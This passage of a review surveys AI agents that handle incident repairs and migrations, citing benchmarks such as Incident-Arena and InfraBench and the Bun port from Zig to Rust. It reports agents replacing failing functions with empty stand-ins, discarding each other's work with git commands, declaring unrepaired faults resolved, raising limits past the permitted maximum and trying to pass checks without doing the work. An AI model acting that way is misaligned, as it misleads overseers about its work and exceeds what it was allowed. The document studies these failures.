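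Keep-agent also uses fixed rules, written for the open-source alert-management program Keep, to group alerts, mostly by the program or page each alert names. It then calls a model once to diagnose the incidents and plan repairs. RAG gives its model the same instructions and evidence but has the model group the alerts too. Grouping by rules raised the score from 23.5 to 41.3 with Kimi K2.5 and from 8.2 to 31.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna. A team that wants an agent to handle alerts should therefore probably group them with fixed rules.

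Repairs were so rare that the differences between methods mean little. Runbook's 2.4% is about four faults over three runs. Keep-agent was the only method to group, locate and repair the same fault, which it did once with Kimi K2.5 and twice with GPT-5.6 Luna.

The agents often acted on the right service but used the wrong remedy. ReAct with Kimi K2.5 took 46 actions, 44 of them on faults that it never repaired. Tian and colleagues compare two runs in which a service was set to use a bad version of its program, so the remedy was a rollback. Keep-agent rolled the service back three minutes after the fault began, and it recovered in time. Claude Code also identified the service, but it first tried two configuration changes and a patch that the policy layer rejected. It rolled the service back two minutes before the benchmark removed the fault, too late for the repair to take effect.

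Tian and colleagues also measured failed and slow customer requests as a percentage of those in a run where nobody intervened. Runbook's figure of 111% suggests that its restarts and rollbacks did more harm than good, but the measure seems to vary a good deal by chance. ORBIT, an agent that took no action, got 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other, and OpsMem got 124.3% with Kimi K2.5 after only five actions in three runs. The measure therefore can't show whether any of the agents helped customers.

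### How much the low repair rate means

The repair rate of at most 2.4% comes from an extreme test. Tian and colleagues chose 60 faults an hour to put agents under pressure, and they don't claim that this many is normal. They also used two cheaper models and kept spending below $8 a run. Stronger models would probably do better. The best configuration in *Incident-Arena*, which includes GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of its trials, although those agents had an hour for each task.

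Time also limited repairs. Installing a new version of a program to repair a fault can take minutes, and an agent that noticed the fault in its second session might have only a few minutes left. To see the effect of less time pressure, the researchers tested ReAct with Kimi K2.5 in some shorter runs in which the faults stayed active until the end.

| Run | Grouped | Repaired | Grouped, located and repaired |
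|---|---|---|---|
| 5 faults | 80.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| 10 faults | 72.8% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| About 60 faults | 69.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Grouping declined only slightly as the number of faults grew, but the repair rate fell almost to zero. The shorter runs differed in other ways, including how often the agent started and how long each fault lasted, so the number of faults may not explain the whole decline. Even with five faults and plenty of time, the agent repaired only half of them.

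The ranking is also uncertain. The researchers ran each method once per application, and ReAct's score on one application ranged from 7.3 to 20.1 when they changed the sequence of faults. The comparison is fairer than this range implies, because they tested all the methods on the same sequence, but a different sequence could easily reverse a gap of a few points. An agent also gets no credit for a correct diagnosis if it uses words the benchmark doesn't recognise. No human engineers took the test, so the results don't show how many of the 60 faults a person would have repaired.

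### From a correct diagnosis to the wrong action

*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) examined the step between diagnosis and repair on its own. The researchers injected faults into six services of a demonstration shop and recorded 302 incidents, averaging about 42,000 log entries each. A model received the evidence and had to name the faulty service, the type of fault and a recovery plan. The plan consisted of an operation, its target and any other details needed, such as a new memory limit. The researchers compared each plan with a list of valid plans for that incident.

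The five models tested came from the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families, but the paper doesn't give their versions. The best results came from a setup that retrieved relevant material for the model before it answered. With this setup, the models named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents but proposed a valid plan in only 36.8% to 60.3%. When a model identified both the service and the fault type correctly, 39.5% to 62.0% of its plans were invalid with retrieval, and 59.1% to 75.3% were invalid without it.

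The next table gives the lowest and highest results among the five models with retrieval.

| Fault | Suitable repair | Named the right service | Proposed a valid plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded processor | Add copies of the service | 100% | 100% |
| Crashed program | Restart it | 97–100% | 92–100% |
| Network delay | Restart the service | 100% | 92–100% |
| Broken-off web requests | Undo the routing change | 82–100% | 33–100% |
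| Web requests returning errors | Undo the routing change | 85–98% | 15–75% |
| Too little memory | Raise the memory limit | 97–100% | 29–65% |
| DNS faults | Repair the name lookup | 88–100% | 0% |

The models did well when the repair was to restart a service or add copies of it, and badly when it was to change a setting, a traffic rule or the connection to another service. In the garden shop, a model might correctly report that the web service can't look up the database but then propose restarting the web service.

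Of the invalid plans, 67.9% had the wrong operation, while only 1.3% had the right operation but the wrong target. In UnderSpecBench, by contrast, agents given vague deletion requests often acted on the wrong object. For a repair, the diagnosis has usually identified the affected service already, so it is harder to decide what to do to it.

Qi and colleagues also gave the correct diagnoses to a fixed table that assigns one remedy to each type of fault. Its plans were valid in 59.9% of incidents. The best model, from the GLM family, produced valid plans for 60.5% of the incidents it had diagnosed correctly. The model therefore added little over the table at this stage, although both had trouble with faults that need more specific information.

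The percentages may make the models look worse than they are. Of the invalid plans, 29.7% proposed a plausible operation but were incomplete. Qwen's DNS plans, for example, often left out the connection that needed repair. An engineer could fill in the missing detail, but a program that carries out plans automatically could not. All 96 DNS incidents count as failures for every model. Without them, GLM's share of valid plans would rise from 60% to about 88%.

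A live test only partly supports the labels. The researchers injected the same 302 faults again and carried out Qwen's plans. All 146 plans labeled valid restored the service. But the published results count a plan as successful only if it had already been labeled valid, so they don't show whether any of the 156 plans labeled invalid would have worked.

Another possible weakness is that the researchers created the faults with Chaos Mesh, a program that deliberately disturbs a system. Clark and colleagues object that such programs produce symptoms without an underlying defect, so the only real repair is to stop the program. Their own benchmark therefore introduces faulty settings and code. This different kind of fault may help explain why their agents did better, repairing 68% to 89% of correctly diagnosed faults. Another likely reason is that their agents could try a repair, see the result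 and try again, while the models in Qi and colleagues' study had to commit to one plan.

Teams can respond by connecting each diagnosis to a specific procedure. For example, the runbook for DNS faults could state that restarts don't help and require the agent to name the broken entry. The harness could then refuse any repair that doesn't name it. Neither group of researchers tested this, but it addresses the most common errors that Qi and colleagues found.

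### Database repairs by people and programs

Unlike the comparisons so far, *DBA-Bench* (2026), which tests repairs on live databases, includes a human baseline. Fu and colleagues report that human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%. These percentages match 99 and 19 of the 106 tasks listed in their overview of the benchmark.

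Many ways of removing a symptom in a database also do damage. Suppose the shop's orders table lacks an index, a structure that lets the database find a row without reading the whole table. Every change to an order then takes longer and blocks other changes while it runs. An agent can clear the queue of blocked changes by ending their connections, but this cancels customers' orders, and the queue soon forms again. A safe repair would add the index without interrupting the orders in progress.

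The gap of 75 percentage points is too large to ignore, but hard to interpret. Fu and colleagues don't name the model behind the automated result. They also don't report how many administrators took part, how experienced they were, or whether they had the same tools and time as the programs. If the administrators had an afternoon for each fault and the agent had ten minutes, the comparison would mean much less. The benchmark's size is also unclear, since *DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as having 241 cases on two database systems.

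Their own benchmark suggests that database repair remains difficult for current models. It has 454 test cases, some based on real incidents at a company. The agent gets a user's complaint, a set of queries that reproduces the problem and a live database to investigate. The best agent, a simple loop with GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24, and most others scored below 45.

These scores combine the database's performance after the repair with a model's assessment of the agent's written report, including whether its advice is safe, so they aren't repair rates. Zhao and colleagues also selected cases that a reference agent had found difficult, so agents would probably score higher on ordinary faults. Still, GPT-6 Astra is far stronger than the models in SRE-Marathon, so the use of cheap models is unlikely to be the only reason for the poor repair results there.

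### What companies report from their own systems

The results that companies have published from agents working on real incidents mostly concern assistance to engineers. The agent that D'Antonio and Xie studied at Amazon left the repairs to engineers. Microsoft reported a 60% reduction for Nissist, and Tencent reported 73% correct diagnoses for SiriusHelper. Both companies measured their own systems, and neither figure is the share of faults that an agent repaired by itself.

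The same problem affects *DBAgent* (Chen, Chen and colleagues), which describes an agent for incidents in production database clusters. The paper reports a success rate 23% above the strongest alternative and invented content in about 5% of the agent's reports. Both figures come from a benchmark that the agent's developers ran, and the agent's output is a set of recommended repairs. The evidence for commercial products can be similar. Clark and colleagues mention that the launches of two alert-handling products, Devin Oncall and Datadog's Scout 1.0, used SREGym.

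The field figures can therefore look better than the benchmark results without contradicting them. An assistant can save an engineer an hour by finding the right log, even if it would have chosen the wrong repair. Companies also choose where to use an agent and which results to publish, and their incidents include many familiar faults that already have a good runbook.

To compare an agent in use with the benchmarks, a company would have to count every alert the agent received, including those it passed to a person. It would also have to count the faults the agent repaired without help, how many of those came back within a week, and how many of the agent's actions caused new problems. The company could collect these numbers from its own alerts in a few months, at first by recording the repair the agent proposes and comparing it with what the on-call engineer does.

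## Carrying out migrations

Unlike a repair, which returns a system to a state that worked before, a migration moves it to a state that has never run in production. The steps depend on each other, so a mistake in one can break later ones. The old and new versions often run side by side for weeks, and somebody has to keep them consistent. Going back also becomes hard at some point, which depends on what is being migrated.

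| What moves | Example in the shop | When going back becomes costly |
|---|---|---|
| Code, to a new language or library | Rewrite the worker in another programming language | When the new program saves data that the old one can't read |
| A database, to a new structure or engine | Replace Oracle with PostgreSQL, a different database program | When the new database has taken orders that the old one lacks |
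| Services, to a new platform | Move the web service to another cloud provider | When the shop shuts down the old servers |

### Changing one column in five steps

Suppose a shop's orders table has 10 million rows and stores each total as text, such as "12.50". The shop wants to store totals as whole cents (1250) instead, so that programs can add them up without converting them first. If an agent changed the column in place, every program that still reads it as text could fail at once. The usual procedure, called expand and contract, keeps both versions of the column until the new one has worked for a while.

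| Step | What the agent may do alone | What to check before going on | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. **Expand.** Add an empty column, `total_cents`, and make the web service write both columns | Write the change and try it in staging. A person approves the plan for production | New orders have a value in both columns | Stop writing to the new column and delete it |
| 2. **Copy.** Fill the new column for old orders | Run the copy in batches, with permission to write only to the new column | No row has an empty `total_cents`, and pages load as fast as before | Clear the copied values and copy again |
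| 3. **Compare.** Check every new value against the old one | Everything, with read-only access | No unexplained difference remains | Nothing to undo. Correct the bad rows and compare again |
| 4. **Switch.** Make programs read the new column | Prepare the switch, and reverse it if errors rise. A person approves it | Pages, emails and refunds show the right totals, first for 1% of customers and then for everyone | Read the old column again, which is still up to date |
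| 5. **Contract.** Stop writing the old column, then delete it | List the programs that still read the old column. A person deletes it | Nothing has read the old column for a full accounting period, and a recent backup restores correctly | Rebuild the old column from the new one, and get anything missing from a backup |

The web service has to start writing to both the old and new columns before the copy begins. Otherwise, orders that arrive during the copy may have no value in the new column. The copying program should also fill a cell only if it is still empty. Suppose the program reads "12.50" from the old column, and the customer then adds a trowel, which makes the total 15.00. The web service writes 1500 to the new column. Without the check for an empty cell, the program would then overwrite the correct 1500 with 1250.

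Copying the data in batches lets customers keep using the shop. A single command that updates 10 million rows could block customers' changes until it finishes. If the agent instead updates the rows in 2,000 batches of 5,000, each batch blocks very little, and the agent can pause between batches when pages load slowly.

Going back is easy until the end of step 4, because both columns stay current. It becomes harder once the web service stops writing the old column, since each new order is then stored only in the new form. The team should wait a while after that before deleting the old column. A month may not be enough if the tax report, which also reads the old column, runs once a year.

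### What a row count misses

A team in a hurry may replace the comparison in step 3 with a row count. Suppose the copy gets 0.01% of the rows wrong:

10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 bad rows

For example, 1,000 early orders might have a comma in the total, as in "12,50". If the copying program ignores everything after the comma, it stores 1200 cents instead of 1250. The table still has 10 million rows and no empty cells, so neither count reveals the error. Comparing the new values with the old column does, because 1200 cents is 12.00, not 12.50.

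A random sample would probably miss it too. A sample of 100 rows has about a 1% chance of including a bad one, and the team would need about 30,000 rows for a 95% chance. A program can compare all 10 million rows without anyone reading them, so there is little reason to sample.

If the comparison reuses the copying program's conversion rule, it will repeat any mistake in that rule and still report a match. This can easily happen when one agent writes both programs. The payment company's record of what each customer paid is a better check, because it doesn't depend on either column.

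### Google's code migrations

The best-documented large migrations by language models are of code. Google's advertising business identified users, campaigns and other things with 32-bit numbers, which can't exceed 2,147,483,647. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers used a system based on language models to move 39 kinds of identifier to 64 bits over twelve months. Developers had earlier spent about two years migrating one kind by hand.

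1. A code index finds every reference to the identifier, then the references to those references, up to five steps away.
2. Fixed rules separate places that need a change from those that don't, and leave doubtful ones for a developer.
3. A version of Google's Gemini model edits each file. It also puts identifiers above 10 billion into the tests, so that they exercise the new range.
4. Automatic checks discard an edit if it changes only the spacing, can't be parsed, breaks the build or fails a test. The model also has to confirm that the change was necessary.
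5. A developer inspects the result, corrects it and sends it to the code's owners for approval.

The tests matter because the compiler doesn't catch every error a migration introduces. In the paper's example, a program reads the first bit of a 32-bit identifier by shifting it 31 places. A 64-bit identifier needs a shift of 63, but the old line still compiles.

*How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes the same work and three other migrations. It gives no figures for one of these, the removal of code left over from old experiments. The other two replace outdated libraries, JUnit 3 (for writing tests) and Joda (for handling dates and times).

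| Migration | Size | The model's share | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, in Ziftci and colleagues | 595 code changes | 69% of edited characters | About 50%, by the developers' estimate |
| Identifiers, in Nikolov and colleagues | Not given | 80% of modifications | About 50%, by the engineers' estimate |
| JUnit 3 to JUnit 4 | 5,359 files in three months | About 87% of its code went in unchanged | Not given |
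| Joda to Java's own time library | Still under way | Not given | About 89% for small groups of files, by experts' estimate |

The model generated 74% of the 595 code changes, and developers wrote the other 26% themselves. People later edited more than half of the model's changes, so 36% of all the changes came from the model and needed no human edits. Nikolov and colleagues report that engineers usually had to undo some of the model's edits.

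Three developers estimated the 50% saving, but they had also helped improve the tool, and nobody timed the work. That saving is still plausible, given how much of the typing the model did. A bigger saving may depend more on reviewers than on the model. In the JUnit migration, human review was the bottleneck, and the team limited the number of changes it generated each week.

The tool also didn't help release the changes to production. Two of the 39 identifiers affected so many teams that the code's owners had to release the changes slowly and watch for trouble. The release needs care because the old programs can't store any identifier Google issues above the old limit.

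Rogers and Ranganathan (2026), who both work at Google, claim a larger gain in *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration*, a post on Google Cloud's website. They say that Google moved large models from TensorFlow to JAX, two machine learning libraries, six times faster with AI.

### Moving services to another kind of processor

Google has also been adapting its services to run on Arm processors as well as the older x86 type. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 38,156 code changes, or commits, made so far for this migration. Google has adapted about 30,000 of more than 100,000 software packages.

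Engineers first fix the tests that fail on Arm, then set up automatic tests and releases for both Arm and x86. They run the new release on some Arm machines and watch its speed and stability. They let the scheduling program place the service on either type of machine only after this trial. For its largest services, Google did this last step one job at a time. Because the x86 version still exists, engineers can move a service back by restricting it to x86 machines.

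Code changes made up only 1% of the commits, although the teams had expected the code to be the hard part. Changes to build and release settings made up 84%. Google's tools for making one edit in many places produced 95% of those commits, but only 1% of the 757 commits that changed how programs run on test and production machines. A Gemini model sorted the commits into categories, so the shares are approximate.

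Another 940 commits, about 2.5%, reversed earlier changes or removed leftovers. The paper counts the two together, so the 2.5% isn't a failure rate, but it shows that a team should plan for both.

Several problems came from behaviour that nobody had written down, so an agent that read only the documentation would have had no warning of them. Some programs ran out of memory because engineers had tuned their memory limits for x86. Others had memory-ordering bugs that x86 had masked for years.

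### Porting Bun in 11 days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust between 3 and 14 May 2026. Zig requires programmers to release memory themselves, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes they make in doing so. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an unreleased Anthropic model for much of the work.

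1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data must stay in memory.
2. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.
3. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version and two others looked for errors. The reviewers saw the code but not the first agent's reasoning. A fourth agent applied the corrections.
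4. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. The agents then fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

The model use cost about $165,000 at list prices, not counting Sumner's own time or anything after the merge, when the Rust code became the project's main version. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

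The port relied on unusually good tests. They are written in TypeScript, so the team could run them on both versions, and they make more than a million checks on each operating system. Sumner says that nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he confirmed they were running. A company with an old billing system and 40 tests couldn't expect the same result.

The agents also failed in ways that would be dangerous in production. About two minutes into the main translation, they began running git commands that hid or discarded each other's work. Later, when told to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Each time, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. This was reasonable in separate copies of a code project, but on a live database the lost work might have been customers' orders.

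By 8 July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The table gives three of Sumner's examples.

| Zig version | Rust version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| An action inside an internal check always ran | Rust removed the check from release builds, and the action with it | Live page updates failed in some projects, although debug builds worked |
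| Bun ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text | The conversion stopped the program | Bun crashed when it read the text |
| Bun had room for 8.4 million long filenames | An agent left a temporary value in place, which lowered the limit to 270,272 | Bun crashed in large projects |

All three got past a million checks and two reviewing agents per file. Nobody had written a test with 300,000 filenames, because the old version handled that many without trouble.

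These 19 were found after the merge but before the stable release, which *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced on 20 August. Bun's notes for version 1.4.1, released on 4 September, list 202 fixes, at least 12 of them for regressions in 1.4.0. Some web requests stopped too early, some downloads could lose their last part, and a command for deleting folders failed. The notes don't attribute these regressions to the port, and version 1.4 also added many features, so the number of translation errors that reached the stable release is unknown.

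However, Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. Prisma, which runs customers' programs on Bun, provides some outside evidence. In a test that read the same stored file repeatedly, the Zig version's memory use passed 900 MiB and kept growing until the system stopped it, while an early Rust build peaked at about 118 MiB. The Rust version also recovered its database connections after a pause, which earlier versions had failed to do. Prisma launched its service on the Rust version but still says people need to review the translated code.

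### Code that compiles but doesn't work

Benchmarks suggest that Bun is an exception. *ScarfBench* (2026) has 204 tasks in which an agent moves a Java business application to a different framework, the library that supplies the application's basic structure. Agents often produced code that compiled and started but failed the application's original tests. *ScarfBench* concludes that such migrations are beyond current agents, but it dates from May, and stronger models have appeared since.

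*OS-Bench* (2026) has 140 tasks that ask an agent to make software for one operating system work on another. The scoring also tests whether the software still works on the original system, which is easy to forget to check. This check matters in any migration where old and new systems run side by side. If an agent adapts the shop's worker to a new queue and breaks it on the old one, the shop can't go back to the old queue.

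The scores for database code are high but mean less than they seem to. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) compared three ways of translating Oracle database code to PostgreSQL.

| Method | Accepted translations | Translations that PostgreSQL installed or ran |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that combines fixed rules and a model | 91.9% | 284 |
| Model alone | 90.5% | 275 |
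| Fixed rules alone | 14.2% | 6 |

Most of the translations went through only static checks, which examine code without running it, so the 91.9% is mostly the share that passed those checks. The researchers ran each method once, so the 1.4-point gap between the first two could be chance, but fixed rules alone clearly weren't enough.

*Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tested the same kind of translation and found that a simple program that copied the most similar known answer did better than every system that used a language model. Either the tasks resembled one another closely or the scoring rewarded resemblance. In both cases, a good score wouldn't show that an agent can translate an unusual 20-year-old procedure.

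It can also be hard to tell whether a test covers the whole migration. *Continuous Benchmark Generation for Evaluating Enterprise-scale LLM Agents* (2025) built tests automatically from services that a company had already moved to a new platform. In four projects, everything the method selected belonged to the migration, but it found only 25% to 67% of what it should have, so an agent could pass such a test and leave much of the migration undone.

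In some migrations, one agent writes a description of the old database, and other agents generate the new code from it. *Leakage-Resistant Evaluation of AI-Generated Database Specifications in Specification-Driven Migration* (2026) warns that errors in the description affect everything the later agents build and deploy. For example, if the description omits the rule that a cancelled order keeps its number, the new system will omit it too, and tests generated from the same description will still pass.

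*A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation* (2026) recommends that models only propose translations, while ordinary programs work out the order of the steps, enforce the checks and record the results. Google's identifier migration divided the work in much the same way, which is some evidence that this approach works on a large scale.

### From code to live data

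All these results concern code, even when the code belongs to a database. No published study appears to have scored an agent on copying live rows and moving customers to a new database, and good results with code don't show how well agents would do this.

An agent can work on a separate copy of the code, but new orders keep arriving during a data migration. Once programs use a wrong value, its effects spread into refunds, emails and tax reports, and restoring the database doesn't recall emails that were already sent.

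Errors in migrated data are also harder to correct by hand than errors in code. If 87% of a model's code goes in unchanged, reviewers can fix the rest. But if a migration copied 87% of 10 million rows correctly, 1.3 million would be wrong, too many to correct one by one. An agent should therefore write a program to convert the rows instead of converting them itself. A model that converts rows one at a time may make a different mistake in each, but a program applies the same rule to every row, so people can review the rule, try it on a recent copy of the production data and run it again after a correction.

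Code migration suits agents because they can run tests thousands of times, and each failure helps them find the error. Agents can check data migrations in the same way by comparing old and new values, but this shows only whether the values match, not what people use them for.

Suppose the shop's staff have always marked cancelled orders by typing "-1" as the total. They never wrote this down, because the old system worked with it. The copying program correctly converts "-1" to −100 cents, and the comparison finds no difference. But the monthly cancellation report looks for −1, so after the switch it lists no cancellations. The team could find the problem before the switch by producing last month's reports from both columns and comparing them line by line. An agent can do that with read-only access if the inventory includes the reports.

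## Confirming that a change held and undoing it if not

In the migration above, the team compared old and new values before moving customers to the new column. Repairs seldom get such a careful check. An agent often changes something, sees that the alert has stopped and reports success.

### Why a quiet alarm isn't proof

An alert can stop even though the problem remains, because the measurement it depends on can improve for other reasons. Suppose an online shop has an alert for failed orders, and an agent responds to it by restarting the web service. No orders arrive during the restart, so none fail and the alert stops. It would also stop if the monitoring program crashed, if the agent raised the alert's threshold, or if most customers stopped ordering for the night.

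Fu and colleagues showed how a brief success can mislead an agent. In a modified task from their benchmark, Incident-Arena, a separate program reintroduced a database fault about once a second, so no repair could hold. The agent still reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 runs. Each time, it had successfully written a test value to the database in the moment before the fault returned. On the ordinary version of the task, it repaired the fault and reported this correctly in all 17 runs.

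Built-in health checks have a similar weakness. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that Kubernetes classifies a program only as healthy or unhealthy, and that an agent's plan can fail while the software returns its normal success code. The shop's web service could pass such a check while showing every customer a price of zero.

### Six checks, in order

Suppose orders fail at busy times because the web service is limited to 10 database connections at once, and the agent raises the limit to 40. The table lists the checks that should follow.

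| Check | What to do in the shop | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Function | Place a test order and find it in the database | The repair didn't work |
| 2. Live traffic | Watch errors and delays through a busy hour | The limit is still too low, or old orders are still waiting |
| 3. Restart | Restart the web service and place another test order | The agent changed the running program but not its configuration file |
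| 4. Preserved data | Compare earlier orders with the payment company's records | The agent deleted waiting orders to make the errors stop |
| 5. Nothing else altered | Compare settings with a copy from before the repair, and run the sales report | The web service now takes all the connections, so the report can't get one |
| 6. Leftovers removed | Delete the test orders, withdraw temporary access and close the incident | A forgotten permission remains in place |

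The engineer should restart the web service during a quiet hour or restart one copy at a time. The agent should save a record of the data and settings before it starts the repair, because the fourth and fifth checks need one.

An agent may need to copy data even before diagnosing the fault. In one task, Gao and colleagues had agents recover a damaged database from its log of recent writes. Opening the database before copying the log could make the database discard the data needed for the recovery. Agents in 13 of the 18 combinations of harness and model made this kind of mistake at least once.

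### What remains after the service works

That task is one of 12 in InfraBench, which appeared in August 2026. The tasks range from switching on a server remotely to setting up storage across several machines. Each of the 18 combinations attempted every task three times, usually with a 30-minute limit. Gao and colleagues then sorted the individual checks by what they tested.

| Kind of check | Passed | Share |
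|---|---|---|
| Function: does the service work now? | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| Durability: does the repair survive a restart? | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| Cleanup: has the agent removed what it should? | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

These figures come from different sets of checks on different tasks, not from successive checks of the same repairs. They therefore don't show what share of working repairs failed after a restart, and multiplying them would be meaningless.

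The cleanup checks come from only two tasks. One reproduces an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a registry. Good attempts restored the service and passed 14 of 15 checks but left a marker that labelled the incident as open, which only one of 54 attempts removed. On the other task, agents passed 44% of the cleanup checks. The agents also weren't given the list of checks, so some may have lacked information about what to clean up. The 38.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents clean up elsewhere, but all 18 combinations left something behind.

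Average scores can hide this unfinished work when they include partial credit. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, had a mean score of 89.2% but completed 28 of its 36 attempts (77.8%) perfectly. A team that mistook the mean for a success rate would expect about four imperfect attempts instead of the actual eight.

### Correct repairs that fail anyway

Incident-Arena, from autumn 2026, gives no partial credit. Its 20 tasks use three applications: a business-management program, an online shop and a workplace chat service. Fu and colleagues ran ten combinations of harness and model at every available reasoning setting, three times per task, for 3,000 trials.

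After the agent reports that it has finished, the benchmark sends new traffic for three minutes and measures errors, delays and completed requests. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then checks that the protected data are intact and that the agent changed only what it was allowed to. A trial passes only if all these checks succeed. The researchers confirmed that the reference solution passes every task and that taking no action fails.

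The paper's abstract gives 64.3% as the best result. For GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, the conclusion gives 65% and a chart gives 60%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Across all settings, the model passed 59% of its trials. Its estimated chance of passing the same task three times in a row was only 41%.

Agents usually made a correct change early, after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials they carried out every action in the reference solution, yet only 966 of these trials (59%) passed. That rate may be a few points too low, because the paper's pass totals don't match. Its analysis of actions includes 1,039 passes in 2,967 trials, while its results table lists 1,139 in all 3,000. The 33 trials missing from the analysis can explain at most 33 of the 100 missing passes.

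The 672 failures had three main causes.

- **Early declaration.** In 340 trials, the only problem was that the service still performed badly after the agent declared success. Sometimes a queue was still emptying or a restart was still under way. More often, the fault had left damage, such as duplicate records, that the agent hadn't repaired. Waiting alone would not have fixed those cases.
- **Later harmful edits.** Another 329 trials failed a safety check, often because the agent kept changing things. In 38 of them, it had corrected the limit on database connections and then raised it above the permitted maximum.
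- **Repairs that didn't last.** Some changes worked when the agent declared success but failed after a restart or when the fault's trigger recurred. This happened in 782 failed trials across the whole benchmark, including trials with incomplete repairs.

Agents that changed nothing more after the full repair passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that made further changes. Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action also did better than those that took longer. This may not conflict with the failures from early declaration, because an agent that sees continuing errors will keep working, so the delay may be a sign of trouble rather than its cause. Comparing trials of the same task doesn't rule that out. The sensible response is to keep measuring but make another change only if a check fails, although the researchers didn't test that instruction.

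Incomplete repairs were a bigger problem on the 12 tasks with several faults. In 595 trials, the agent made only part of the necessary repair, and in 549 of these it declared the work complete. Only 15 of the 595 passed. In about 27% and 32% of their failed trials, however, the two GPT-6 models never declared that they had finished.

More reasoning helped little. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The interval around the 4.6-point gain runs from −4.8 to 13.8, so there may have been no gain. An agent can't tell by reasoning alone whether a queue has emptied, so it has to measure the queue again.

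Agents in both benchmarks sometimes tried to pass the checks without doing the work properly, so a team should keep its checks where the agent can't access them.

### How long to watch

The second check in the table runs on live traffic and needs enough requests to reveal a problem, such as a change that raises the share of failed requests from 0.1% to 0.3%.

| Requests observed | Expected errors at 0.1% | Expected errors at 0.3% |
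|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 60 |

After 1,000 requests, chance can easily hide the difference. If errors occur independently, the healthy service will produce three or more errors about 8% of the time, and the damaged one will produce at most one about 20% of the time. After 20,000 requests, a limit of 40 errors would misclassify either service less than 0.3% of the time.

At two requests a second, the shop takes almost three hours to receive 20,000 requests. In three minutes it receives 360, with 0.4 errors expected without the problem and 1.1 with it. A three-minute check can therefore catch a service that is completely broken but not one whose error rate has tripled.

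The team can use two limits, one for severe failures and one for smaller problems. If five of the first 50 requests fail, it should undo the change at once. Otherwise, it should keep watching until the nightly backup and any other job that might cause trouble have run, because even 20,000 requests on a quiet afternoon won't show whether the change works during those jobs. Errors also tend to cluster. One customer who keeps pressing a broken button can produce 30 of them, so someone should look at the errors as well as count them.

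### Releasing a change gradually

A gradual release limits the damage a bad change can do while the team watches for problems. The shop might send 5% of its customers to the new version of the web service and the rest to the old one. If the new version rejects every order, 95% of customers can still place orders. Rollback is quick because the old version is still running, and a program only has to send everyone back to it. Running both versions at once also makes it fairer to compare them, since they get their traffic at the same time of day.

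However, the new version then takes longer to receive enough requests. With 5% of the shop's traffic, 20,000 requests would take more than two days. The team could use the 5% stage to find severe faults, then move to 50%, where the same number takes less than six hours. A gradual release also does little to protect shared data. If the new version writes wrong totals to the orders table, the old version will read them too.

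Researchers have built programs that enforce a similar procedure on agents. *ARBITER* (2026) describes a controller for Kubernetes that requires each proposed action to name its target, its expected effect, an observation period and a condition for rollback. The controller records the current state, applies the change only to the named target and monitors the result. It restores the old state if the programs stop being ready for work, but only when the action was adding copies of a program or changing its share of the processor. This check wouldn't detect a program that was running but giving wrong results, such as an online shop displaying the wrong prices.

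*A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes another controller, which saves the system's state before certain changes. If service levels drop within the next few seconds, the controller reverses the change and sends the agent the reason. A few seconds is long enough to detect a crash but far too short to detect a small rise in errors.

### Undoing a failed repair and trying again

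If a repair makes things worse, the agent has to undo it before trying something else. Otherwise, the next attempt has to fix both the original fault and the damage from the first. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes the Stratus agent, which was designed around this idea.

1. One part of the system detects the fault and another diagnoses it, both with read-only access.
2. Stratus records the current state and calculates a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, missed service targets and unhealthy machines.
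3. A third part makes a plan and carries out at most 20 commands. Stratus saves the previous state of each resource the commands change.
4. If the severity is no higher than before, Stratus keeps the changes. If it is higher, an undo program reverses them, starting with the most recent.
5. If the fault remains, Stratus tries another plan, up to a limit of nine retries.

In one of the paper's examples, the severity starts at 15, rises to 22 during an upgrade and then falls to 11, so Stratus keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty program version raises the severity from 15 to 30, so Stratus restores the earlier state. The rule guarantees only that the severity is no higher after an attempt than before it. Customers still get worse service until the undo finishes.

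The researchers tested three versions of Stratus with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that runs demonstration applications.

| Version | Problems solved | Share |
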